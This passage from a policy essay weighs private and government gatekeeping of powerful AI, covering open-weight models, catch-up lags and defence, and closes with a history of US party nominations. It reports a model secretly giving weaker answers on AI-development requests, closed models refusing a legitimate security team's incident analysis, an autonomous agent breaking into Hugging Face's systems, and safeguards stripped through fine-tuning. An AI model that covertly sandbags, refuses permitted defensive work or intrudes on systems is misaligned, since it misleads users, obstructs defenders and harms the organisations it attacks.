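Suppose a well-funded developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power and publishes its weights as soon as it catches up. R is then 10, so with h at 1.4 the developer catches up in 1.6 years if g is 3, or in about six months if g is 60. The individual with a hundred chips gets the capability the day the weights are published. The delay for everyone therefore depends on the fastest developer willing to publish, however cautious the others are. In 2026, AISI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months.

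The individual still needs a few chips to run the model, but this too is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. As a result, countries without the hardware to train their own models can download smaller ones and adapt them to local needs, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* presents this as a benefit. But a reckless actor can also download these models and remove their safeguards.

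Publication is also only one of several ways around a gate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models an attacker who takes whichever of four routes opens first: stealing the weights, distilling a closed model, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a foreign release. If each route independently took four years to open on average, with a constant chance of opening at any time, the first would open after an average of one year. Closing one route completely would lengthen that average only to 16 months. A gatekeeper that completely blocks the route it controls can therefore still gain little time if other companies leave theirs open.

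### Harms that need a fixed level, and advantages that depend on a lead

A short delay may be worthless against some threats and decisive against others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose spending on computing grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget, who benefits only from cheaper chips and better algorithms. It calls a performance measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because a leader near the limit can hardly improve further while the follower still can. A measure without a limit is usually mighty. Under certain conditions on how it grows, the exception is a measure that rises very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

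How much an improvement in a model matters depends on what the user wants to do with it. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a better model gets it right 99.9% of the time. Someone who checks the work after every step will barely notice the difference, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to leave the model alone, because the first model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake and the second about 693. The same is true of chess programs. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a better program is no use to someone who only wants to beat people, though it still helps against other programs.

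Many feared misuses need only a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through the main steps of making a biological weapon. Once a model can do this reliably, the attacker gains little from a better one, and frontier developers' two-year lead does not reduce the threat. If the restricted side keeps benefiting from some progress in hardware and algorithms, chip restrictions can only postpone the harm.

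Military or commercial advantage often depends on being ahead of somebody else. Amodei, for example, mainly fears that an authoritarian state will use more powerful models to gain military superiority. Chip controls may preserve such a lead for much longer, which is why Toner finds them far more promising for limiting who can build the largest clusters than for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement. The hopeful view of gatekeeping is therefore compatible with the view that it only buys time, as long as the two views concern different dangers.

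Real threats don't always fit one category. An attacker may need only a fixed level of skill to break into one company, but the number of targets and the speed of the attack have no obvious limit, and success depends partly on how good the defenders are. Fogelson and colleagues' results concern the long run and give no dates. Even on a meek measure, where the leader's advantage eventually shrinks, it grows first, so a government could see the gap widen for years and wrongly conclude that its controls had made the lead permanent.

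### Using the lead for defence

If leading developers stay ahead, their better models might protect people against the weaker ones that attackers obtain. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could use their models to find software flaws before attackers do. Leading developers can also run many more copies at once, which would help even if attackers' models became equally good. Toner accepts this argument only in part. Someone has to build the defensive tools and persuade organisations to install them, and many useful preparations don't involve AI at all. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term societal adaptation for measures that reduce the harm expected once a capability has spread to a given extent.

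Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time when selected defenders get a model before the public, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If defenders deploy their protection at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the probability is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Each rate is the average number of times the event would happen in a year, so a job that takes two months on average has a rate of 6.

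Software patching looks fairly promising on this formula. A frontier model can search for flaws in the same programs that attackers will later examine, and a fixed flaw stays fixed however many people get the weaker model. Suppose defenders take two months on average to find a flaw, fix it and install the patch, attackers need a year to find a substitute, and the head start is six months. Defenders then have an 83% chance of finishing first. But a patch doesn't protect a hospital or power company until that organization installs it, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't. Commey notes that generating possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking every patch. Months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but Toner worries that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure could be extremely difficult.

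Vaccines are much slower. Researchers have to identify the pathogen, then design, test and manufacture the vaccine, and health services have to give it to millions of people. A better model may speed up the design but can help less with the other steps. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed unusually fast, took most of a year to reach the public. If protection takes a year on average and the other assumptions stay the same, the defenders' chance falls to 32%. Extending the head start can't raise it above 50%, because attackers are then as likely as defenders to finish first.

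The vaccine developers may not know which pathogen to prepare for, since an attacker can choose it. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a very capable model for predicting protein structures could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Toner therefore suggests preparations that don't depend on guessing the threat, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses. She also suggests checking orders for synthetic DNA, which would make the companies that sell it gatekeepers at a later stage, when the attacker has the model but still needs the materials. She is not a specialist and offers these ideas as sketches. Some would take years to carry out, and she judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

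### Whom the delay holds back

A delay helps only if it holds attackers back more than defenders. Commey warns that restricting a model may hold defenders back more, because a state agency or well-funded criminal group can steal or distil it, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software usually can't. In an illustrative case, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years to find a substitute for a restricted model and ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years, so defenders go without the capability for longer than attackers do.

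A gate still works against opportunists, who have few other ways to get a capable model and would gain almost its full benefit from a public release. The case for delay is strongest where many people with little skill or money might cause serious harm. In Commey's simulations, permanent control does best when such misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. Giving defenders early access and then releasing the model does better when misuse is fairly high but broad access would also help defence. These results depend heavily on the values Commey chose to test, so a developer can use them to work out what it should measure before a release, but not to decide whether to go ahead.

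Toner accepts that the strategy could fail. Researchers might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer. Progress might also be so fast that defenders face several new threats at once. She limits her argument to people misusing AI, and has less faith in adaptation if the danger comes from models that escape human control, because societies have long experience of adjusting to dangerous tools but have never had to adjust to machines more capable than themselves. Against that danger, a few months' delay is a weak substitute for preventing anyone from training the model, as Barnett wants.

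## The view that private gatekeepers will fail or should not be trusted

Supporters of private controls on access to powerful AI want someone to maintain them, whether they expect the controls to last or only to buy time. Critics object on two grounds, which they often mix. One is that the controls will fail, so relying on them leaves society badly prepared. The other is that a few private companies have no right to decide who gets powerful AI, however well they do it. Either objection could be right without the other, because a company's controls could work or fail whether or not it had a public mandate.

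The two claims are also in slight tension, because if outsiders can match any model within months, a gatekeeper's power over access never lasts long. A critic can still hold both, since a few months' lead in finding software flaws may matter a great deal to a bank or an army.

### Why the gates might not hold

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on nonproliferation, by which they mean any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models or a ban on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread and that falling costs let more people use it. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Institute, they add that AI has no physical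 bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that the public gets access to frontier capabilities within a few months at most.

Supporters of controls on computing would reply that advanced chips are such a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, calling chip export controls a modest measure that a country may reasonably use to keep its lead. They doubt that these controls can keep dangerous capabilities from the public, which can download open-weight models or pay for closed ones. But open-weight models will stay close behind closed ones only if well-funded developers keep publishing their weights, and those developers could stop, by choice or by government order.

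Narayanan and Kapoor, like Toner, expect enforcement to become steadily harsher as training gets cheaper. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, so a government determined to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and eventually paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every release or limit researchers' freedom to move abroad. Their argument is a serious objection to permanent control but a weaker one to a delay of several months. They accept that testing before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run".

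Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what happens when a gatekeeper fails. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Somebody might also steal the weights or discover a much cheaper way to train such models. A society that had relied on gatekeepers would then have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years and became a standard part of defence even though anyone could download them. They want to guard against biological attacks by tracking dangerous materials and, as Toner suggests, screening orders for synthetic DNA.

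This argument counts against gates only if having them leads people to neglect other defences. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that this is happening, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the US cybersecurity agency CISA by $700 million while tightening control over Anthropic's models. But the administration might have proposed the cut anyway, and Anthropic gave money and free use of its models for cyber defence when it restricted Mythos. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the neglect more convincingly. They point out that a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government has a poor record of providing these. That is also a problem for their own proposal, because defences that depend on competent government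 may not arrive in time.

Their case assumes that AI is a "normal" technology, which people can keep under control as they have others. They concede that if AI became superintelligent, releasing models openly might make it harder to control. They advise governments to support open releases cautiously and be ready to change course. However, a government that changed course could restrict only future models.

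Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can also push people towards unsupervised AI. If they can't get a model through a monitored service, they may turn to informal channels or providers outside Western regulation. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employers had prohibited. But how office workers treat an inconvenient rule is weak evidence of whether would-be attackers find good substitutes.

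Gomes also disputes that closed models are safe from tampering. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. But closed models differ from open-weight models, because OpenAI can screen what customers submit or withdraw the service. Gomes still wants gatekeeping, and proposes building it into new chips. The chips would record large training runs and lose some of their abilities if they failed to check in with an authority. This would depend heavily on Nvidia and TSMC, so two of the current gatekeepers would keep their role.

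### Who gave these companies the decision

Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), would object to private gatekeeping even if no one could get around it. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks the effort to prevent this is producing a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of companies decide who may do advanced research and on what.

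Konwinski's example is Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When a user asked about hacking or biology, the system openly passed the request to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported that when a request seemed to concern developing frontier AI models, Fable deliberately gave a less effective answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it would avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. After researchers criticised the policy, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. This ended the secrecy but did not address Konwinski's objection that Anthropic's staff "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

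One reply is that any business may decline to sell something it thinks dangerous. A developer who publishes weights also decides for everyone, and can't reverse that decision. Konwinski's principle therefore supports public rules for dangerous models more than openness, and he doesn't ask for openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where independent scientists could use frontier-scale computing. But he concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. Those companies would probably still have the strongest models, and somebody would still have to decide who could use them.

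The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution*, accepts more gatekeeping than Konwinski does. She thinks people who want to use the most dangerous capabilities should have to prove who they are, as drivers do. She grants that Anthropic may have acted responsibly in April 2026, when it offered its Mythos model to about 50 vetted partners instead of the public. But she objects that one firm decided this alone, without public deliberation or anyone to answer to.

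Stanger doubts that the industry can fix this by creating its own overseer. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions, and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. AI companies could give an overseer stronger powers than Facebook did, but as long as they write its charter, they can decide what it may review.

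Anthropic could choose who should defend themselves first because it had trained the model, though nobody had appointed it to do so. It kept choosing after the public release, since Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Lawfare, only participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected cyber defenders, could use Mythos 5, which has far fewer safeguards.

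Countries face the same difficulty as companies. A foreign financial regulator may conclude that its banks need Mythos to find their own weaknesses, but ORF Middle East points out that the regulator can't compel a private American company to provide it. Few countries could build a substitute. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and cloud regions with AI chips in only 30. A company that decides which governments to help must also make political judgements, such as whether to help an ally that is becoming less democratic. Employees who are good at testing models have no special competence in such judgements, and foreign citizens can't vote them out.

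### The open-weight letter and its signatories

The objection to concentrated power became an industry campaign with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers. It was dated 24 July, when the reported ban on Chinese open-weight models was under discussion. Nvidia's copy of the letter lists the 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

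The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of released weights, but argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that a small number of closed models would create "single points of failure". The letter asks the government to expand access to computing and avoid premature restrictions. It also defends distillation as legitimate, but accepts that companies may have valid complaints about people who unlawfully extract value from closed models.

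Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers on which customers can run open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise pay more for closed models, and Hugging Face's business is hosting open ones. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which also signed. Four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power signed as well. Open weights would make users less dependent on a few model developers, but users would still need chips, and the letter does not propose to break up chip ownership.

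When the letter launched, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the biggest companies that hadn't signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google later signed. Their signatures make it harder to argue that every seller of closed models wants to suppress open ones, though signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model.

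David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in July that the leading closed developers were "already a duopoly" by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Sacks thinks that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" and that a licensing agency would create long queues and help China.

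Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden frontier companies and spare smaller ones, for example by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training budget. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, but said that open models only partly solve this, since they need computing too. Kahn sides with him on regulation in general and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison applies less well to an industry where training one model can cost billions. Amodei's exemptions would protect a small start-up, but not an open-weight developer large enough to compete with Anthropic, which is the competitor Sacks has in mind.

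### Whether gates hinder defenders

The letter's signatories also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They could point to an incident from earlier the same month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the response team wanted AI to help analyse it.

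The team first sent the material to frontier models hosted by other companies. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, and kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Hugging Face's later technical report named the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

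Safeguards on closed models did obstruct a legitimate defender during a real incident, and an open-weight model completed the work. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but added that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its disclosure did not attribute any additional damage to the refusals.

Sacks concluded more broadly that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, though Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. The article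 adds that the Trump administration had made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of releasing the American models. If so, the companies were not solely responsible for the refusals that Sacks blamed on them.

Hugging Face did not know at first which model had powered the attacking agent. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. This supports the signatories' warning that closed models can fail out of public view, but it doesn't show that attackers already had equivalent open-weight models, which would be the strongest reason to give such models to every defender.

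A gatekeeper can also make exceptions for people it has checked. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives vetted defenders more help with security work. But a team that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for an application to be approved, so vetting would have to happen in advance. It would also have to include hospitals and volunteer programmers, not only well-known technology companies.

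Some security experts who complain about restrictions want access to a closed model. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration in June 2026 to reverse its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their letter is evidence that defenders value powerful models, but it doesn't show that the public should be able to download them.

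The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that restricting open weights could weaken preparation for cyberattacks. He recalls that people gave similar warnings about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that the alarm passed both times. Those false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence about each new model, but they offer little reassurance about models that can break into a company on their own.

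### Biology and the charge of self-interest

In Anthropic's published reply to the letter, Amodei agreed that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

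Narayanan and Kapoor would question the claim that the materials are easy to obtain. They argue that an attacker also needs equipment and practical skill that no text can fully convey, so society can intervene at those later stages. If the materials really are easy to obtain, screening DNA orders will stop few attackers, and keeping the model from them matters more. If the laboratory work remains difficult, a leaked model does less harm and later checks do more good. Which case holds may change as models become better at teaching laboratory skills.

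Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions. Sacks's suspicion applies here too, because even the same test for open and closed models might favour closed ones. A closed developer could pass by showing that its filters and account checks stop dangerous requests, while an open-weight developer could not rely on safeguards that users can remove. Anthropic would then gain when a competitor failed, even if the test had measured the danger correctly.

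Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to have someone else design and run the tests, but it doesn't show whether the biological claim is true. Likewise, Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't show whether the letter's claim about defenders is true. Both sides are asking for policies that suit their businesses, so outsiders have to check the evidence themselves.

### What evidence can settle

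Researchers can measure much of what the two sides dispute, including how often closed models refuse verified security teams, how long vetting takes, how much a model helps novices with laboratory tasks, and how soon open-weight models match closed ones. If vetting proved quick and reliable, the Hugging Face case would be a much weaker argument against gatekeeping. A closed model's safeguards would protect people only briefly if open-weight models kept matching the best closed models within months.

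None of these measurements would show who is entitled to decide. Konwinski could accept that Anthropic had judged every risk correctly and still deny that Anthropic was entitled to make that judgement. Facts do matter to the question in an emergency, because a company that discovers a serious danger before any public body can act has a stronger case for temporarily withholding a model. That case weakens as governments gain the time and expertise to decide for themselves.

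Letting a government decide who deploys powerful AI would address the objection that nobody elected the companies, but other objections about authority would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they regard the belief that AI poses a catastrophic risk as one of these. On their view, even an elected government would exceed its authority if it restricted deployment because of that belief.

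## How parties kept out dangerous candidates and what weakened them

For most of American history, a small circle of party leaders decided which presidential candidates had a realistic chance of winning. They lost much of that power after 1968, and political scientists still disagree about why they lost it and how much good it had done. The United States is the case most often compared with AI companies. Its two main parties win almost every national election, which makes their nominations a chokepoint. In many other democracies, populist outsiders form their own parties, but in the United States they do better to capture one of the existing two, as Albert and La Raja point out in *Feeble Gatekeepers* (2025).

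### Nominations before 1972

In *The Good Old Days?*, Kamarck (2018) describes a mostly private nominating process. Every four years, local party officials held a series of meetings that ended in a state convention, which chose delegates to the party's national convention. In some states, a powerful boss, often a mayor, governor or senator, picked the delegates. In others, officials bargained over them in private. A presidential candidate needed a majority of the delegates, and so had to win over the leaders who controlled them.

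Early in the twentieth century, reformers introduced primaries, in which a party's ordinary voters help choose its candidates. Primaries soon decided most nominations for Congress, but not for president. No more than 19 states held a presidential primary in any election year from 1932 to 1968, and in many of them voters elected delegates who were not pledged to any national candidate. Entering a primary was often a sign of weakness. John F. Kennedy entered primaries in 1960 because party leaders doubted that a Catholic could win, and his victory in largely Protestant West Virginia helped persuade them that he could.

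Winning primaries helped Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee much less. He had become famous through televised hearings on organised crime, which also damaged several fellow Democrats. In 1952 he won 12 of the 15 Democratic primaries and more than 3 million votes. Party bosses blocked him anyway, and the convention nominated Adlai Stevenson, who had received about 78,000 primary votes.

The political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018) argue in *How Democracies Die* that parties, more than voters, keep would-be autocrats out of power. They worry about any politician who rejects democratic rules, denies that opponents are legitimate, tolerates violence or seems willing to curtail civil liberties. In an article for The New Republic, they credit the old convention system with keeping such people from the presidency. Henry Ford, Huey Long, Joseph McCarthy and George Wallace all had large followings,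 but a candidate without support among state and local politicians could not win a nomination, so most outsiders never tried.

Ford, a carmaker whose newspaper published a long series of antisemitic articles, was a popular choice for president. According to History News Network, he won Michigan's Republican presidential primary in 1916 without campaigning. In 1923 Collier's magazine polled about 260,000 of its readers, and JTA's *Ford Leads Harding in Presidential Poll* reported 88,865 votes for Ford against 51,755 for the sitting president, Warren Harding. Ford led in all but five states. A magazine's readers are not a representative sample of voters, but few people who have never held office attract that much support.

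Levitsky and Ziblatt acknowledge that this system was run by an "old-boys network" that largely shut out women, minorities, the poor and anyone without political connections. The bosses also used their power to protect themselves. Kefauver, whom they blocked, was no demagogue, and he later refused to sign the Southern Manifesto, the 1956 declaration by southern politicians against school desegregation. The bosses could stop an inconvenient candidate as easily as a dangerous one, and voters had no way to overrule them.

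### The reforms after 1968

That arrangement broke down over the Vietnam War. In 1968 two opponents of the war, Eugene McCarthy and Robert Kennedy, competed in the Democratic primaries, and President Lyndon Johnson dropped his re-election campaign. An assassin killed Kennedy in June. The convention then nominated Johnson's vice president, Hubert Humphrey, who had not entered any primaries. State parties had chosen a quarter of the delegates in 1967, before the primaries showed how strongly voters opposed the war. Outside the hall in Chicago, police clubbed protesters. Party leaders tried to calm the delegates by promising a commission on the rules, which became known as the McGovern-Fraser Commission after its two chairmen.

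The commission's rules required caucuses, the local party meetings where the choice of delegates began, to admit anyone who wished to be known as a Democrat, take place on the same day across a state, and record which presidential candidate each participant preferred. The commission did not require primaries, but many state leaders found the new caucuses complicated and hard to control, so they switched to primaries. According to Kamarck, two state chairmen encouraged the switch because supporters of George McGovern, the anti-war candidate, had taken over their states' caucuses in 1972. The reforms also required delegates to follow the primary results. Republicans changed partly by accident, because Democratic state legislatures often passed laws creating primaries for both parties.

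| Year | Presidential primaries | Primaries with a binding vote on the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 15 | 3 |
| 1972 | 21 | 12 |
| 1976 | 27 | 17 |
| 1980 | 37 | 33 |
| 2016 | 40 | 40 |

By 1976, voters in primaries chose 73% of Democratic delegates, up from 38% eight years earlier.

Party leaders lost the recognised right to choose candidates as well as the means to do so. In the 1980s the Democrats tried to restore some of their leaders' influence by giving them and elected officials automatic votes at the convention, as "superdelegates". For six contests the superdelegates ratified the result of the primaries. In 2008 the race between Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton was close enough for superdelegates to decide it. Many voters were appalled to learn this, and many superdelegates also thought it would be wrong to overrule the primaries. One of them, Donna Brazile, threatened to quit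 her post in the party if superdelegates settled the nomination.

### Control before the voting began

McGovern won the Democratic nomination in 1972, and Jimmy Carter, another outsider, won it in 1976. After that, outsiders mostly lost, including the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, the Baptist preacher Pat Robertson, the television commentator Pat Buchanan and the publisher Steve Forbes. Levitsky and Ziblatt attribute this to the "invisible primary", the journalist Arthur Hadley's term for the competition to win over donors, activists, newspaper editors and state politicians in the months before anyone votes. Candidates needed these allies to campaign in dozens of states.

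*The Party Decides* (2008), by the political scientists Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller, turned this idea into a theory. It counts officeholders, interest groups and activists as part of the party, along with its officials. These people compared the candidates early and endorsed their choice, which brought that candidate money, staff and attention. In the contests the book studies, from 1980 onwards, early endorsements predicted the nominee better than polls, fundraising or press coverage. But politicians like to endorse a likely winner, so endorsements may partly have followed a candidate's success.

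Donald Trump's nomination in 2016 counts against the theory, because he had almost no support from leading Republicans until he had won enough delegates to secure the nomination. One defence is that the theory describes what happens when a party's leaders agree, and in 2016 Republican leaders never settled on an alternative. But if leaders can stop an outsider only when they agree early, they are much weaker than the old bosses, who could reject a candidate first and choose a nominee later, at the convention.

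Cohen, Karol and colleagues (2016) reconsidered the question that autumn in *Party Versus Faction in the Reformed Presidential Nominating System*. They wrote that party regulars were having more trouble than in the 1980s and 1990s because new political media, large amounts of early money and conflict among party factions made it easier for outsiders to challenge the leaders' choice. This explanation fits the 2016 nomination, but they offered it afterwards. Party leaders still have some power. In 2020, two of Joe Biden's rivals withdrew and endorsed him within days of his victory in South Carolina, and he went on to defeat Bernie Sanders, an independent senator running as a Democrat.

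### Money from outside the parties

Party leaders could once deny a candidate money. Albert and La Raja argue that leaders can still withhold it, but that the candidate can now find it elsewhere. Some of it comes from groups that spend independently of the candidates. In the 2022 Republican primaries, the conservative group Club for Growth Action spent $47.5 million. It spent more than $2.6 million supporting Mary Miller, a far-right member of Congress from Illinois, and $1.3 million opposing Rodney Davis, a more moderate member running for the same redrawn seat. Miller defeated Davis, who had voted for a commission to investigate the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

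These figures show that outside groups can pay for an insurgency, but not how many results they change, because the groups choose contests they hope to win. The groups also don't always back insurgents. United Democracy Project, a pro-Israel group, was the biggest outside spender in the 2024 primaries, and two of its main targets were left-wing members of Congress, who lost to more moderate Democrats. Money can't always save an established politician. In 2014 Eric Cantor, the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives, outspent his challenger Dave Brat by 40 to 1 and lost.

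Small donations are a second source. Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020), in *Social Media and Political Contributions*, tested whether Twitter helped newcomers to raise them. They counted donations below $1,000 to 1,834 politicians who opened accounts between 2009 and 2014 and ran for Congress, in the weeks before and after each one joined. Donations might have risen anyway, for example because the campaign was getting busier, so the researchers compared the rise in states with high Twitter use with the rise in states with low use, assuming that other influences would be similar in both.

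For politicians who had never won a seat in Congress, joining Twitter in a state with many users rather than few raised donations over a whole campaign by 1 to 3.1%. The effect was negligible for experienced politicians. The extra money came from new donors, which suggests that Twitter introduced candidates to people who had not heard of them. Campaign spending, television advertising and press coverage did not jump at the same time, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

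An effect of 3% will rarely decide a nomination. It also doesn't show whether the newcomers who benefit are dangerous, since a newcomer may be a moderate school governor or an extremist. Petrova and colleagues present the result as good news for political competition, but it can also support a complaint about weak gatekeeping. The average may also hide a few very large gains. In *The Returns to Viral Media*, Boken, Draca and colleagues matched the small donations that members of Congress received each day in 2019 and 2020 with the attention they got on Twitter. Most of the financial benefit went to a few politicians. That pattern would help a celebrity much more than an ordinary newcomer.

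### Cable television and social media

Before cable television, a candidate who wanted to reach the whole country depended on a few broadcasters and newspapers. Albert and La Raja argue that cable channels, talk radio and partisan websites gave insurgents national audiences without the party's help, and that social media then let them address supporters directly. Several right-wing broadcasters supported or sympathized with Trump, and he also benefited from coverage by outlets that opposed him. Levitsky and Ziblatt cite one estimate that the Twitter accounts of MSNBC, CNN, CBS and NBC mentioned him twice as often as Hillary Clinton, and another that he received up to $2 billion worth of free coverage during the primaries. He therefore had less need for the advertising and endorsements that party allies help provide. But he was already a television star, and the estimates don't show how many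 votes the coverage won him.

*Platforms, Politics, and the Crisis of Democracy* (*Platforms, Politics*, 2025) criticises much of the research on social media for studying only how false information affects individuals. Some results of that research are shaky. For example, other researchers failed to replicate the well-known finding that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. The article proposes that digital networks matter more for how they help people organise. They connect extremists who were once scattered, and politicians can then bring these groups into a conservative party as voters and activists. Its main example is Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, which transformed the Republican Party within a few years. The account is plausible, but a case study can't show how far the party would have changed without the networks.

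### Hollow organisations

Albert and La Raja think these changes did so much damage because they happened together. In their view, a party can keep insurgents out only if it has some control over nominations, campaign money and political communication. By the time Trump ran, the Republican Party had lost much of its control over all three, and was less an organisation than a brand that an outsider could take over.

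Primaries have become more important because competition between the parties has declined. From 1872 to 1958, about a third of elections to the House of Representatives were decided by less than ten percentage points. Over the past six decades, that share has averaged 15%. In a safe district, whoever wins the dominant party's primary will almost certainly win the seat, and few people vote in primaries. In 2018, Republican primaries for Congress drew 9.3% of voting-age adults and Democratic ones 8.9%. The average number of candidates in a House primary rose from 5.2 in 2010 to 7.3 in 2020. In a crowded Republican primary with 2018's turnout, someone could win with 30% of the vote, or less than 3% of voting-age adults.

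Voters' strong dislike of the other party can also make leaders less able to refuse a candidate. Albert and La Raja draw on research by Peter Buisseret and Richard Van Weelden, who argue that outsiders do better when voters are highly polarised, because such voters will support their party's nominee, however much they dislike him, rather than vote for the other side. Leaders also fear that an outsider they block will run separately and split the vote.

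The evidence about who votes in primaries is weaker. In large surveys from 2010, 71% of Republican primary voters who also gave money or worked on a campaign thought the party was more moderate than they were, compared with 49% of Republicans who voted only in the general election. But some of Albert and La Raja's most dramatic figures come from a much smaller survey in 2024, in which all 18 such activists agreed that elected officials talk too much and do too little.

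### Whether primaries made Congress more extreme

If primaries favour extremists, a state's politicians should become more extreme after it introduces primaries. Hirano, Snyder and colleagues (2010), in *Primary Elections and Partisan Polarization in the U.S. Congress*, tested this in seven states that made primaries for Congress compulsory unusually late, between 1938 and 1976. They used a standard score that rates members of Congress from liberal to conservative by their votes. They measured how far each member was from the party's average, in the direction away from the other party. They compared each state's members before and after the change, allowing for shifts in the national parties over the same years.

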